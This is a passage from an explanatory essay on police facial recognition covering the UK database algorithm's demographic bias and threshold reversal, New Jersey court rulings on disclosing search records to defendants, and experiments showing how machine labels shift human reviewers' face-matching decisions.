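False positive rates also varied by age. At a threshold of 0.80, they ranged from 2.2 to 5.2 per cent in the three age groups under 42, but were 0.1 per cent among older people. At the stricter threshold of 0.90, the software found 98 per cent of Asian people who were in the database, 91 per cent of white people and 87 per cent of Black people. A missed match may benefit a suspect, but police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people.

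### From the laboratory to 19 million photographs

The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well lit, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Nobody would expect a still from a shop camera to do as well. The size of the database makes a further difference. The national collection is about 106 times as large as the one in the test. If the additional photographs behaved like those in the test and the comparisons were independent, the 2.7 per cent rate at a threshold of 0.80 would become

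1 − (1 − 0.027)^106 ≈ 0.94,

so 94 per cent of searches for absent people would return a false match. The 0.2 per cent rate at 0.85 would become about 19 per cent. These are rough figures, since one unusual probe can resemble many strangers at once, but they suggest that a threshold which looks safe in a test of 180,000 photographs may not be safe in the national database.

The mix of people in the database also matters, because most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe. If the national database had the same mix as the 2020 to 2022 arrest figures that the National Physical Laboratory uses in its report, it would hold roughly 190,000 photographs of Black women, six times as many as in the test, and 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many. White men would then have many more potential lookalikes than they did in the test, so the gap between the groups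 could be much smaller than in the table. The table shows that the algorithm is biased, but it doesn't measure how much that bias affects police work.

The laboratory also calculated who would be falsely ranked first if about 10 per cent of the people in the probe images were Black, as in the arrest figures, while its own database stayed evenly divided. A threshold of 0.70 emptied the list in 87 per cent of searches, so fewer innocent people of every group appeared. For every 1,000 searches for people not in the database, the number of Black people falsely ranked first fell from about 140 without a threshold to about 32 with it, while the number of white people fell from 630 to 56. The bias appears worse when measured by share, because white people benefited more and Black people went from 14 to 25 per cent of top-ranked false candidates.

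### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police chiefs raised the threshold after they learned of the bias, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, which drew on internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council. The higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent and, according to the documents, greatly reduced the bias. The council, which coordinates British forces, reversed the decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

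The two accounts differ on the timing. Wilding and Boffey report that the police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and that the reversal came the month after the increase. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later inspection, dates both the announcement of the increase and the reversal to November 2024.

So about 420 of every 1,000 searches stopped producing a potential match. Neither account gives the number of those that would have led to the right person, which is the figure that matters most for judging the decision. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only seven true matches in every 100. The drop in police work may have been much larger because most of the lost results were false, in which case the forces were complaining about losing bad leads, or because real probe images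 are so poor that true matches score low, which would justify the complaint. Probably both are partly true. Police could have found out by searching with poor-quality images from solved cases in which they already knew the offender. But the inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to judge how much the searches contributed to their investigations.

Pete Fussey, who reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". The police can fairly reply that unsolved assaults also harm people, but their argument would be stronger if they knew how many correct identifications the lower threshold had preserved.

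The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters which threshold was in use, but it is probably 0.80 or lower. The Home Office says the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at the operational setting. In the test, at a threshold of 0.85, it did so in only 97.4 per cent. The overall false positive rate was 2.7 per cent at 0.80 and 32.6 per cent at 0.70. The Home Office says the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances", but these apparently include the setting the police use.

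It also argues that a trained user and an investigating officer check every potential match. South Wales Police relied on much the same safeguard in *Bridges*, but the Court of Appeal rejected it as an answer to the question of bias.

Cognitec's customers kept these results quiet, and trade secrecy had nothing to do with the delay. The National Physical Laboratory found the bias without Cognitec's source code, which stayed secret throughout. *Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, dates the first findings to March 2024, 21 months before publication. Ministers heard of the bias in October 2024, and the Home Office received the final report in April 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at Britain's data protection regulator, complained that nobody had told the ICO until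 the week before, despite its regular meetings with the Home Office and police.

It is unclear whether the bias has led to wrongful arrests. By November 2025, forces had reported none from searches of the national database. In January 2026, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer of South Asian descent, over a burglary 100 miles from his home. He says the police admitted the arrest "may have been the result of bias", while the force denies it was unlawful, according to Biometric Update's *London testing facial recognition app for police as another false match surfaces*. The police inspectorate later examined the question nationally but could not answer it with certainty.

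The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from IDEMIA and says police can run it at settings with no significant differences between groups. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government plans to make it available to forces in 2027. The newer algorithm may well be better, but the Cognitec software also had a setting, 0.85, at which differences in false positives were not statistically significant, and police preferred a more permissive one. The important question is therefore which threshold forces will accept once they see how many leads the new software returns.

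### Washington's rule, and what testing cannot answer

The British government chose to commission its test. A 2020 Washington State law, in force since July 2021, is meant to make testing possible even if the vendor objects. A state or local agency that deploys facial recognition must require its vendor to provide a technical means of testing the service, such as an interface through which a tester can submit photographs and receive results. The tests must be "legitimate, independent, and reasonable", and may cover accuracy and unfair differences between groups. If they reveal a material unfair difference, the vendor has 90 days to develop and carry out a plan to reduce it. The vendor does not have to disclose proprietary data.

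This bargain protects the vendor's real commercial interest while removing its best excuse for refusing an independent check. However, the vendor chooses the means of access, and the duty to open the service to testers does not provide a tester, money or suitable photographs. Someone testing through an interface may also be using a different version or threshold from the local police. A separate part of the law partly addresses this by requiring agencies to test a service under operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The British government plans to go further in one respect, by requiring police forces to produce evidence from independent tests that their software does not discriminate.

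A tester with a copy of the right version and a representative set of photographs can measure how often a system misses people, how often it returns strangers, and how these errors vary between groups and with the threshold. The tester can also check whether an invented chin changes the candidate list. These results are more useful to a police force than the source code would be, and a vendor can allow the testing without revealing its weights.

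Testing is less useful for finding faults that appear only in rare conditions. If a program mishandles one unusual image format, 4,000 ordinary searches may never reveal it, but an engineer reading the code might notice it in an afternoon. Checking whether the vendor had permission to use its training photographs, or whether they included the test images, requires access to records about those photographs.

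To challenge a particular search, a defendant needs the records of that search. His expert has to know which photograph the police submitted, any edits they made to it and what results the system returned, none of which is in the vendor's code or a national test. With those records, the expert could repeat the search on the same version of the software, then substitute the unedited photograph and see whether the defendant still appeared. This works only if the police kept the image, the settings and some way of reconstructing the database as it stood on the day of the search, since new arrests and deletions keep changing which faces he is ranked against.

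## What must prosecutors disclose to the defence?

The defence normally gets the records of a facial recognition search through discovery, in which prosecutors must hand over information relevant to the case. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 US Supreme Court ruling, the Constitution requires prosecutors to disclose at least the evidence that favours the accused and is material to guilt or punishment, including evidence that would discredit a prosecution witness. New Jersey's court rules give defendants a broader right to anything relevant. In three cases since 2021, the state's judges have decided how far that right extends to information belonging to a software company.

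### Trade secrets and a DNA program

The earliest of these cases concerned DNA. In April 2017, two Jersey City police officers saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police recovered a revolver and a ski mask along the route Corey Pickett had taken as he fled, but several of the DNA samples were unsuitable for ordinary analysis. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company. Its program, TrueAllele, estimates how much better the DNA fits a given person than an unrelated stranger, and it linked Pickett to the gun and the mask.

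In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a founder of the company testified at a pre-trial hearing on whether the method was reliable enough for a jury to hear about. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code and the company's records of testing it. The trial judge refused, but the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision.

The ruling created a two-step procedure. Whoever wants to keep the information secret must first show good cause, for instance that it is a trade secret. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for it. To decide whether he has, the judge considers whether there is a rational basis for ordering a party to try to produce the information, including how far expert testimony supports the request. The judge also considers how specific the request is, how the court could safeguard the company's intellectual property, and any other relevant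 facts.

The usual safeguard is a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. For example, a defence expert might have to read the code on a secure computer and promise not to copy it. The judges thought such an order protected both sides, because intellectual property law exists to stop competitors from stealing secrets, not to keep relevant evidence from a defendant.

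They also pointed to faults found in earlier code reviews. Reviewers of a breathalyser used in New Jersey found significant errors. A 2017 review found that New York City's own DNA program, which prosecutors had relied on in thousands of cases, did not work as intended. People had written the calculations in those programs, so reviewers could probably learn more from their code than from the code of a face-matching network.

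### Francisco Arteaga's thirteen requests

Pickett's prosecutors wanted the jury to hear the software's result, whereas Francisco Arteaga's prosecutors planned to leave the software out of the trial.

On 29 November 2019, a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, and hit an employee with a pistol. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State v. Arteaga* (2023), detectives sent a still from surveillance footage to a state intelligence centre for a facial recognition search. The investigator there found no match but offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent all their raw footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective took a still from it, searched the department's databases and returned Arteaga as a "possible match".

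The New Jersey detectives then put together two photo arrays, each with Arteaga's picture and five others. They showed one to the employee and the other to the shop's manager, who had not been there during the robbery but thought she had spoken to the robber on an earlier visit. Both women picked Arteaga. He said that he had never been to New Jersey and had spent the day with relatives in New York State. A family friend who could have supported his alibi died of Covid-19, according to the New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024).

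Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items. The table groups them by kind. It also shows what the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered in 2026, after Tybear Miles's lawyer copied the list word for word.

| Kind | What Arteaga's lawyers requested | What the court ordered for Miles |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the software | 1. Name, maker, version and year of development | Disclose |
| Inner workings | 2. Source code<br>3. The facial points that the software measures and the weight of each | No source code for now; no specific ruling on the facial points |
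| Accuracy | 4. Error rates and how the testers calculated them<br>5. Results in NIST's tests | Disclose the NIST results and publicly available documents on error rates |
| Images | 6. The original probe image<br>7. Edited copies, with a list of the edits | Disclose |
| Results | 8. The matching database photograph, with its rank or score<br>9. The scores and their scale<br>10. The candidate list, or its first 20 entries, with scores | Disclose; prosecutors had already handed over part of items 8 and 10 |
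| Database | 11. Its size, sources, upkeep, privacy policy and rules on access and deletion | Disclose information about the database |
| Analyst | 12. The analyst's report and notes<br>13. The analyst's name, training and qualifications | Disclose |

Arteaga's prosecutors handed over items 8 and 10: the search report, the stills, the first ten candidates for each still with their scores, and a few handwritten notes. Many of the results showed two separate sets of candidates for the same still, so New York may have used two programs or searched two databases.

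The trial judge refused to order the other eleven items. She reasoned that the New York police were outside the prosecutor's control, that the software had merely supplied a photograph, and that the two witnesses had provided the grounds for arrest.

On appeal, the defence relied on a declaration by the computer scientist Derek Riley. He said that judging the result required knowledge of the New York department's model, its training data and its "class-specific performance" on the images in the case. Without that information, he wrote, nobody could consider the results "scientifically replicable or relevant".

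The New Jersey Appellate Division ordered prosecutors to produce all eleven items. New York police had run the search at New Jersey's request and had already supplied two of the items, so the judges were not convinced that those police were outside the prosecution team. Prosecutors had also argued that the material's value was speculative, but the judges replied that nobody could tell whether it would help the defence without seeing it. They pointed out that if the software had picked the wrong man, the real robber's photograph would not have been in the array shown to the witnesses.

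The order was broad, and the judges relied partly on an outdated account of the technology. They described software that measures "nodal points", the peaks and valleys of a face, and item 3 concerns these points. A modern network may have no list of them to disclose. Prosecutors later complained that some of the thirteen items do not exist, and they are probably right about item 3.

The ruling did little for Arteaga himself. Prosecutors did not appeal, but they said they could not supply the details, largely because the search had taken place in another state. By then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. He pleaded guilty in return for a sentence that Lerer describes as almost time served, and told the New Jersey Monitor that he had to get home to his children. A plea on those terms is poor evidence that the software found the right man, and the plea ended the case before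 anyone could examine the search. Arteaga also recalled that a stranger in the courthouse cells hugged and thanked him because the ruling meant the man was going home.

### The argument that a search is only a lead

The facts of the Miles case were more favourable to prosecutors. The county prosecutor's office argued in *Brief on Behalf of the State of New Jersey* (Signorelli, 2025) that a search which only produces a lead is irrelevant to the trial. Besides the Instagram account, the informant had already given police an address and a description of the girlfriend's car. The office argued that police would have found Miles anyway and would then have interviewed his sister, his former girlfriend and a man from the neighbourhood, who recognised him in surveillance images rather than in a picture selected by the software. It also argued that, because prosecutors would not mention the search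 to the jury, its accuracy could not affect anything the jury had to decide.

This argument is stronger than it would have been in Arteaga's case, where police had found the suspect only through the software and the witnesses did not know him. But whether police would have found Miles without the search is a question of fact, and the defence needs the investigation records to test the prosecution's answer.

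Lerer compared the software to an informant. If a person had given police Miles's name, she argued, prosecutors would have had to disclose information about that person's reliability, even if other witnesses later identified Miles. She also distinguished the relevance of evidence from its importance. If the search turned out to matter little, a judge could choose a mild remedy for failing to disclose the records, such as an instruction to the jury, but the records would still have been relevant beforehand.

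Other law enforcement bodies resisted disclosure less than the county prosecutor did. New Jersey's attorney general conceded that it was prudent to disclose which image police had searched with and what matches they had found. The police chiefs' association accepted that defendants could ask how officers had used the software. Both mainly wanted to restrict access to the software's inner workings.

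### Why the records mattered to Miles

On 24 June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled unanimously that prosecutors must identify the facial recognition tools they used and disclose how they used them. The ACLU of New Jersey, which had supported Miles, called it "one of the first state high court rulings of its kind". The justices gave three reasons why the records could be relevant even if prosecutors never told the jury about the search.

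The defence could use them to give the jury reasons to doubt the identifications. The informant had named two men in the street footage, but as far as the justices could tell, police used the software to get a mugshot of only one, Miles, and no witness had named him as the gunman.

A search can do more damage when the witness is a stranger who views a photo array. Lerer points out that the software may have chosen the suspect's photograph but none of the others. A witness guessing among six equally plausible faces will pick the suspect one time in six, but the chance is higher if the suspect is the only close lookalike. A better algorithm can make this worse when the offender is missing from the database, because it finds a closer lookalike. EPIC's *NJ Court Says Defendant Entitled to Detailed Discovery* (2023) goes further and argues that people and software tend to make the same mistakes,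 so a photo array is likely to reinforce a wrong match.

The court's second reason was that the records could help the defence challenge the investigation. Miles's lawyer could ask the officer what he knew about the software's accuracy, and why he had reported a "positive match" when one of the two programs ranked Miles eighth. The lawyer could also ask about other leads. At the scene, a bystander had handed police a note saying the gunman's last name was Collins and that he had dreadlocks. The justices mentioned the note but did not say whether officers had followed it up. Miles's lawyer argued that the police had tunnel vision, and the date and results of the search would help show when they settled on Miles.

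The third reason, that the records might point to somebody else's guilt, is the weakest on these facts. The justices observed that one search had ranked other people above Miles, but the probe image was the profile photograph of "Fat Daddy", not a picture of the killer. The other candidates resembled Fat Daddy, so they would matter mainly if police had misidentified him. In Arteaga's case the probe image showed the robber, so any of the other candidates might have been the robber. Still, material only has to be relevant to be discoverable, and the defence does not have to prove its theory first.

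### What Miles receives and what he can still ask for

The justices rejected the thirteen items as a checklist for every case, but said that basic information about the search would usually be the minimum for a fair trial. For Miles, that includes the missing scores and their scale. He should also be able to find out who ran the search and what training that person had.

The order requires less disclosure about accuracy. It covers "publicly available documentation related to error rates", and a vendor's private tests or a police department's own trials may not be public. If such tests exist and their owner claims the results are confidential, Miles will probably have to show a particularized need for them.

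The two sides also disagreed about what prosecutors had already disclosed. The State of New Jersey (2026), replying to the outside briefs, said the photograph at the top of each results page was the image police had submitted. Lerer had written that the defence did not know which photograph went into the software or whether anyone had edited it. The order should settle this, because it covers both the original photograph and any edited copies.

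The court reversed the order to produce the source code, but did so "without prejudice", so Miles can ask for it again. The trial judge had read the Arteaga ruling as entitling every defendant to the code whenever police had used facial recognition. He had therefore skipped both steps of the *Pickett* procedure by not considering whether there was good cause to keep the code secret or whether Miles had a particular need for it.

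The justices could have examined those questions themselves but thought it too early. They had no expert evidence about the software police had used on Miles. The public defender had given them Riley's declaration, but Riley had written it about New York's system, for Arteaga's case. Miles's own lawyer also told them, "I don't know that the source code is totally relevant to me."

His lawyer can now take the names and version numbers to an expert, who can say what else the defence needs and why. This might include the source code under a protective order, information about the training data, unpublished test results or a working copy of the program. A specific request backed by an expert would satisfy two of the *Pickett* factors much better than a list copied from another case.

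Identifying the software before arguing about its code makes sense, but the procedure is slow. Miles's lawyer asked for the records in June 2024, two years after the indictment, and the Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial judge in June 2026. Lerer noted in December 2025 that Miles was still in custody. Arteaga had given up a winning argument because he could not face more time in jail, and a defendant in Miles's position may feel the same pressure.

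### When prosecutors cannot produce the records

Neither New Jersey ruling on facial recognition settles what should happen if prosecutors fail to obtain the material. Signorelli complained that courts and lawyers had no guidance on this, and predicted that prosecutors would inevitably be unable to produce some of the material. The justices left the remedy to the trial judge.

Courts often punish a side that withholds evidence by barring it from using that evidence. That would not hurt the prosecution here, since it does not intend to use the search. Excluding the witnesses' identifications would be a serious penalty, but the New Jersey Appellate Division declined to exclude them in Arteaga's case. The judges considered the identification procedures flawed, but not badly enough to keep the identifications from the jury, and they treated the missing discovery as a separate matter. A judge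 could instead tell jurors that prosecutors failed to produce the records, and let them hold that failure against the investigation.

A strong remedy for failing to disclose would give police a reason to keep records and to choose systems whose operators will supply them. Without such a remedy, a department could avoid its obligations by sending its photographs to an agency in another state. Miles's prosecutors may well face this problem, since it is still unclear where his search results came from.

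### Rulings in other states

Courts elsewhere have often accepted that a search used only as a lead requires little disclosure, judging by the decisions that Signorelli collected for the prosecution. In one of them, *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeal court reviewed a conviction in a case where police had used facial recognition. As Signorelli summarises it, the court found that the state's limited disclosure did not violate *Brady*, because neither side had relied on the search at trial and the jury had not based its verdict on it.

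The Florida ruling conflicts with *Miles* less directly than it may seem to. After a conviction, a defendant who relies on *Brady* must generally show a reasonable probability that the missing evidence would have changed the outcome. Miles had not yet stood trial and had only to show that the records were relevant under New Jersey's broader rules. But the reasoning in *Lynch* is somewhat circular, because a jury cannot base its verdict on a search it never hears about, and a defence lawyer can make little use of records that prosecutors have not supplied.

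A more direct conflict comes from *People v. Shah* (2025), in which a New York trial court held that prosecutors did not have to produce facial recognition records where police had used the search as an investigative tool and the victim had picked the defendant from a photo array. Arteaga's facts were similar, yet he won access to all thirteen items. If the robbery had taken place in New York, he might have received much less, even though the same police department would have run the search.

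Signorelli relied most heavily on *People v. Knight* (2020), also from New York. In that case, a detective had viewed and saved only the first thirteen candidates, and the court held that giving those photographs to the defence was enough. The judge stressed that police had not shown any of the images to a witness. In the Miles case, however, police had shown the informant a mugshot of the man the software picked out.

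### Defendants who do not know about the search

Miles knew about the search in his case because the officer's report described it. When Arteaga's lawyers asked for their thirteen items, they called his case the first known and disclosed use of facial recognition in New Jersey. It was probably not the first use, since the state intelligence centre was already running searches for local detectives in 2019. Some earlier defendants probably never found out that facial recognition had been used in their cases, but nobody knows how many. In 2024 the state attorney general's office was not tracking which agencies used the technology.

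Defendants who learned of the search did not always get disclosure. More than a year after the Arteaga ruling, Lerer told the New Jersey Monitor that prosecutors were still claiming to have no information about the software and telling defence lawyers to subpoena the information themselves. The appeal judges had rejected that suggestion in Arteaga's case. Lerer's account comes from one side, but it matches what happened to Arteaga.

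Ordinary trial rules can also keep the search from the jury. In *State v. Branch* (2005), the state's highest court held that an officer should not testify that he put a suspect's photograph in an array "upon information received", because jurors might assume that the police had other evidence of guilt they could not reveal. The rule protects defendants, but because of it jurors may hear a witness identify the suspect without learning that software had selected him first.

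The defence can choose to tell jurors that facial recognition software picked out the defendant. That is risky, because some jurors may treat the match as further evidence against the defendant. A lawyer who knows that the probe image was blurred, or that another program ranked the client eighth, can judge whether the risk is worth taking.

EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) interprets the *Miles* ruling as requiring prosecutors to disclose any use of facial recognition in a criminal case. This reading is reasonable given what the justices said about the minimum for a fair trial and the state's rule that discovery is automatic after an indictment. But Miles already knew about the search in his case, so the court did not have to decide how prosecutors should find and report searches that the defence has not asked about. If an officer leaves a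 search out of the report, the prosecutor may not know about it either.

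## Does seeing the machine's answer change what a reviewer decides?

The records that Miles won may show what the officer saw on his screen, but not how it affected his judgement of the faces. Psychologists have studied that effect by asking people to compare pairs of faces while seeing a machine's answer. People usually shift towards the answer, whether it is right or wrong. But they also reject many correct answers, and when the machine is very accurate, those rejections account for most of their mistakes.

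### Telling faces apart and being ready to say "same"

A reviewer who starts accepting more false matches may have become worse at telling faces apart, or just more willing to answer "same". Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates these two explanations. It assumes that each pair of faces gives the reviewer an impression of likeness. Mated pairs give stronger impressions on average, but some non-mated pairs give stronger impressions than some mated ones. The reviewer answers "same" when the impression exceeds a personal cut-off called the criterion, which works much like the software's threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions from mated and non-mated pairs, measured in units of their spread.

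Suppose impressions from mated pairs follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on +1, and those from non-mated pairs follow one centred on −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity is then 2. The table shows what happens if the reviewer lowers her criterion, and what happens if she instead loses some ability, which moves the centres to +0.75 and −0.75.

| Reviewer | Mated pairs she accepts | Non-mated pairs she accepts (false matches) |
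|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 2, criterion 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| Sensitivity 2, criterion −0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% |
| Sensitivity 1.5, criterion 0 | 77.3% | 22.7% |

The reviewer finds more of the true matches with the lower criterion but makes almost twice as many false ones. With the lower sensitivity, she finds fewer true matches and makes more false ones.

Overall accuracy can hide a change of criterion. Lowering a reviewer's criterion to −0.5 nearly doubles her false match rate, but her accuracy falls only from 84.1 to 81.2 per cent if half the pairs are mated, and rises to 90.9 per cent if nine in ten are.

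Researchers cannot observe an impression, so they work backwards from the answers. Let *z*(*p*) be the point on a standard normal curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it. Then

d′ = *z*(share of mated pairs accepted) − *z*(share of non-mated pairs accepted)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(share of mated pairs accepted) + *z*(share of non-mated pairs accepted)].

For the second reviewer in the table, the two values of *z* are 1.5 and −0.5, which gives a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of −0.5. A positive criterion means a reviewer leans towards answering "different".

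### Labels at an imaginary passport gate

In 2018, psychologists at the University of Kent published three experiments modelled on the work of border officers who supervise automatic passport gates. In each, 30 students judged 210 pairs of photographs, of which only 15 showed different people. Every pair carried a label reading "same", "different" or "unresolved". The researchers set the labels themselves, without using real software, and made 60 per cent of them right, 20 per cent wrong and the rest "unresolved".

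They told one group to ignore the labels. They told another that most labels were right but some were wrong, so it was important to check each pair carefully. The table gives the percentage of pairs each group judged correctly.

| Instruction | Mated, right label | Mated, wrong label | Non-mated, right label | Non-mated, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | 81% | 72% | 69% | 61% |
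| Check each pair carefully | 85% | 66% | 70% | 48% |

Even students who tried to ignore the labels did worse when the labels were wrong. Those told to check the labels caught the error in fewer than half of the pairs of different people labelled "same", and missing that error would let an impostor through. The instruction to check may have made people rely on the labels more, although the difference between the two groups on wrongly labelled pairs fell just short of statistical significance.

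In the third experiment, the researchers first gave students reason to trust the labels. The first 140 pairs had no wrong labels, and for half of those pairs the students also learned whether each answer was correct. When wrong labels then appeared, accuracy on mated pairs was 25 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with correct ones, and accuracy on non-mated pairs was 39 points lower. This experiment comes closest to the position of an officer whose software has nearly always been right. But the 39-point drop is uncertain, because each student saw only one wrongly labelled non-mated pair in that final part.

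### Labels move the criterion

The Kent researchers suggested that the labels drew attention away from the faces. If so, labels should make people worse at telling faces apart, whether the labels are right or wrong. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested this in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* with 376 paid volunteers in Maryland. They excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrity faces.

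The volunteers rated 12 difficult pairs on paper, using a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" the faces showed different people to "absolutely certain" they showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. Two other groups also saw a green "same person" label or an orange "different people" label with each pair. The researchers attributed the labels to a computer in one group and to a human in the other. Within each of these groups, half of the volunteers saw a given pair with one label and half saw it with the opposite label, so the labels contained no useful information and any difference between the halves' ratings had to come from the labels.

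| Label | Mated pairs accepted | False matches | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels shifted the criterion by about the same amount in each direction from its level without labels, while sensitivity hardly changed. The sensitivity estimates of 1.24 and 1.38 have overlapping margins of error. That overlap would be weak evidence on its own, but a measure of sensitivity based on the whole rating scale also differed very little between the conditions. People seem to have looked at the faces as carefully as before and then changed how much likeness they required before answering "same".

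Howard and colleagues describe the effect as a full step on the scale, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces match. That holds for answers near the middle of the scale, where a small shift can change an unsure answer to a match. The average rating moved by only 0.39 of a step, and the change was statistically significant for six of the 12 pairs.

The volunteers followed the computer's labels about as much as the human's. A "same" label from the computer raised false matches by 8.7 percentage points compared with a "different" label, and one from a human raised them by 8.3 points. Yet 18 per cent of those asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify a person, compared with 8 per cent of those asked about computers. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be deference to an earlier decision, whether a person or a computer made it.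 If so, a second reviewer who knows a colleague's conclusion faces much the same risk of bias as one who knows the software's.

### Masks, and being told how often the machine is right

A label should matter more when the faces are harder to judge. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 150 people, some of whom saw pairs in which one face had a digital mask. The labels were again uninformative. Accuracy fell from about 80 per cent without masks to between 63 and 70 per cent with them, and the gap between the decision criteria people used under the two labels more than doubled.

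In a second study of 497 people, the same researchers told one group that the algorithm was 65 per cent accurate and another that it was 95 per cent accurate. Both groups saw masked faces, and the labels were actually right half the time.

| Faces and stated accuracy | False matches with "same" label | False matches with "different" label | Gap between criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked, none stated | 21% | 16% | 0.21 |
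| Masked, none stated | 33% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Masked, 65% stated | 29% | 24% | 0.16 |
| Masked, 95% stated | 32% | 21% | 0.25 |

Barragan and colleagues conclude that knowing about possible errors reduces the bias, and the gap between the criteria did shrink. But the table suggests that the information did little for the people a false match would harm. When the label read "same", participants accepted about three in ten non-mated pairs, whatever they had been told. The gap shrank mainly because participants who knew about possible errors accepted more non-mated pairs when the label read "different". The comparison is rough, since the masked group without an accuracy figure had only 50 people and belonged to a separate study.

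In the study of 150 people, those who saw masked faces were less accurate than those who saw unmasked ones, but just as confident. Both groups averaged 1.88 on a scale from 0 ("not sure") to 3 ("absolutely certain"). A reviewer's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to how much they relied on the faces and how much on the label. Police probe images are often poor for other reasons, such as blur or a bad angle, and these studies did not test whether such flaws have the same effect as a mask.

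### How far should a reviewer follow the machine?

Moving the criterion is sometimes reasonable. The output of good software contains information that a sensible reviewer would use, unlike the labels in the Maryland studies, which were uninformative by design.

Take the reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 again, and give her a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time on an equal mixture of mated and non-mated pairs. Before she looks at a pair labelled "same", the odds that it is mated are 19 to 1. An impression of strength *x* is e^(2*x*) times as likely to come from a mated pair as from a non-mated one. To make as few mistakes as possible, she should therefore answer "same" whenever

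19 × e^(2*x*) > 1, which means *x* > −½ ln 19 ≈ −1.47.

With that criterion she gets 96.0 per cent of all pairs right, compared with 84.1 per cent on her own and 95 per cent for the machine. But she also accepts 68 per cent of the machine's false matches, so a reviewer can combine her own judgement with the machine's as well as possible and still miss most of the errors she is there to catch.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer and the machine make mistakes independently, and that wrongly accepting a stranger is no worse than missing a true match. If a false match may lead to an arrest, she should require a closer resemblance before accepting a match. If a false match is 19 times as bad as a missed one, her criterion should return to 0, where it would be without the machine's label. How much she should defer therefore depends on the consequences of errors as well as the machine's accuracy,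 so a reviewer can do well on a test of average accuracy and still be a poor safeguard.

By the first standard, the people in the masked-face study deferred too little. If they believed the machine was 95 per cent accurate, the ideal gap between their criteria would have been more than ten times the actual gap of 0.25. But the 95 per cent figure was false, so they would have done worse by believing it.

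### People with a good machine do worse than the machine

The early experiments did not measure how well the same people performed without help, and their simulated systems were much less accurate than real ones. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) addressed both problems in five experiments with members of the British public recruited online. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 with an on-screen line that began "Computer says". They knew they should correct the computer when they thought it was wrong.

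The answers came from a real face-matching network, but it had classified all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers reversed some of its answers to create mistakes. In most experiments, they reversed the answers for the pairs whose scores were closest to the network's threshold. The table compares the machine's accuracy with that of the groups shown its answers, each of which had between 38 and 53 people.

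| Machine's accuracy | Condition | People alone | People with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Answer only | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Answer and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | Participants knew its accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Participants did not know its accuracy | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 90.5% | Mistakes on pairs that people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5% | Mistakes on pairs that people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% |
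| 54.8% | Participants knew its accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | Participants did not know its accuracy | 76.0% | 75.0% |

An accurate machine helped in every case, typically by seven or eight percentage points. Control groups without help did not improve, so practice does not explain the gain. But people with an accurate machine always did worse than the machine would have done alone.

Most of that shortfall came from participants trusting the machine too little. An average participant in the first row got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong. The machine was wrong on only two, so at least 12 of those 14 mistakes came from rejecting a correct answer. The researchers had told participants truthfully that the machine was right 97.6 per cent of the time.

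People also missed the machine's mistakes. In the same experiment, they were about 15 points less accurate on non-mated pairs when the machine wrongly called them "same", although this figure comes from only two pairs of photographs. In a later experiment, the researchers made one machine fail on easy pairs, which at least about nine in ten people had judged correctly on their own. The wrong labels still lowered accuracy on these pairs, though by less than on hard ones. The researchers had expected participants to correct the easy errors, accept the other answers and so beat the machine, but participants with this machine did no better than those whose machine failed on hard pairs.

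More encouragingly, working with the poor machine, which was little better than chance, did not significantly reduce people's accuracy, even when they did not know how bad it was. Carragher and Hancock infer that people can gauge a machine's quality to some degree. They may be right, but the labels could have influenced people's decisions without changing their overall accuracy. The Maryland volunteers made more false matches when the label read "same", although their overall accuracy barely changed.

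### Rare impostors and the value of a score

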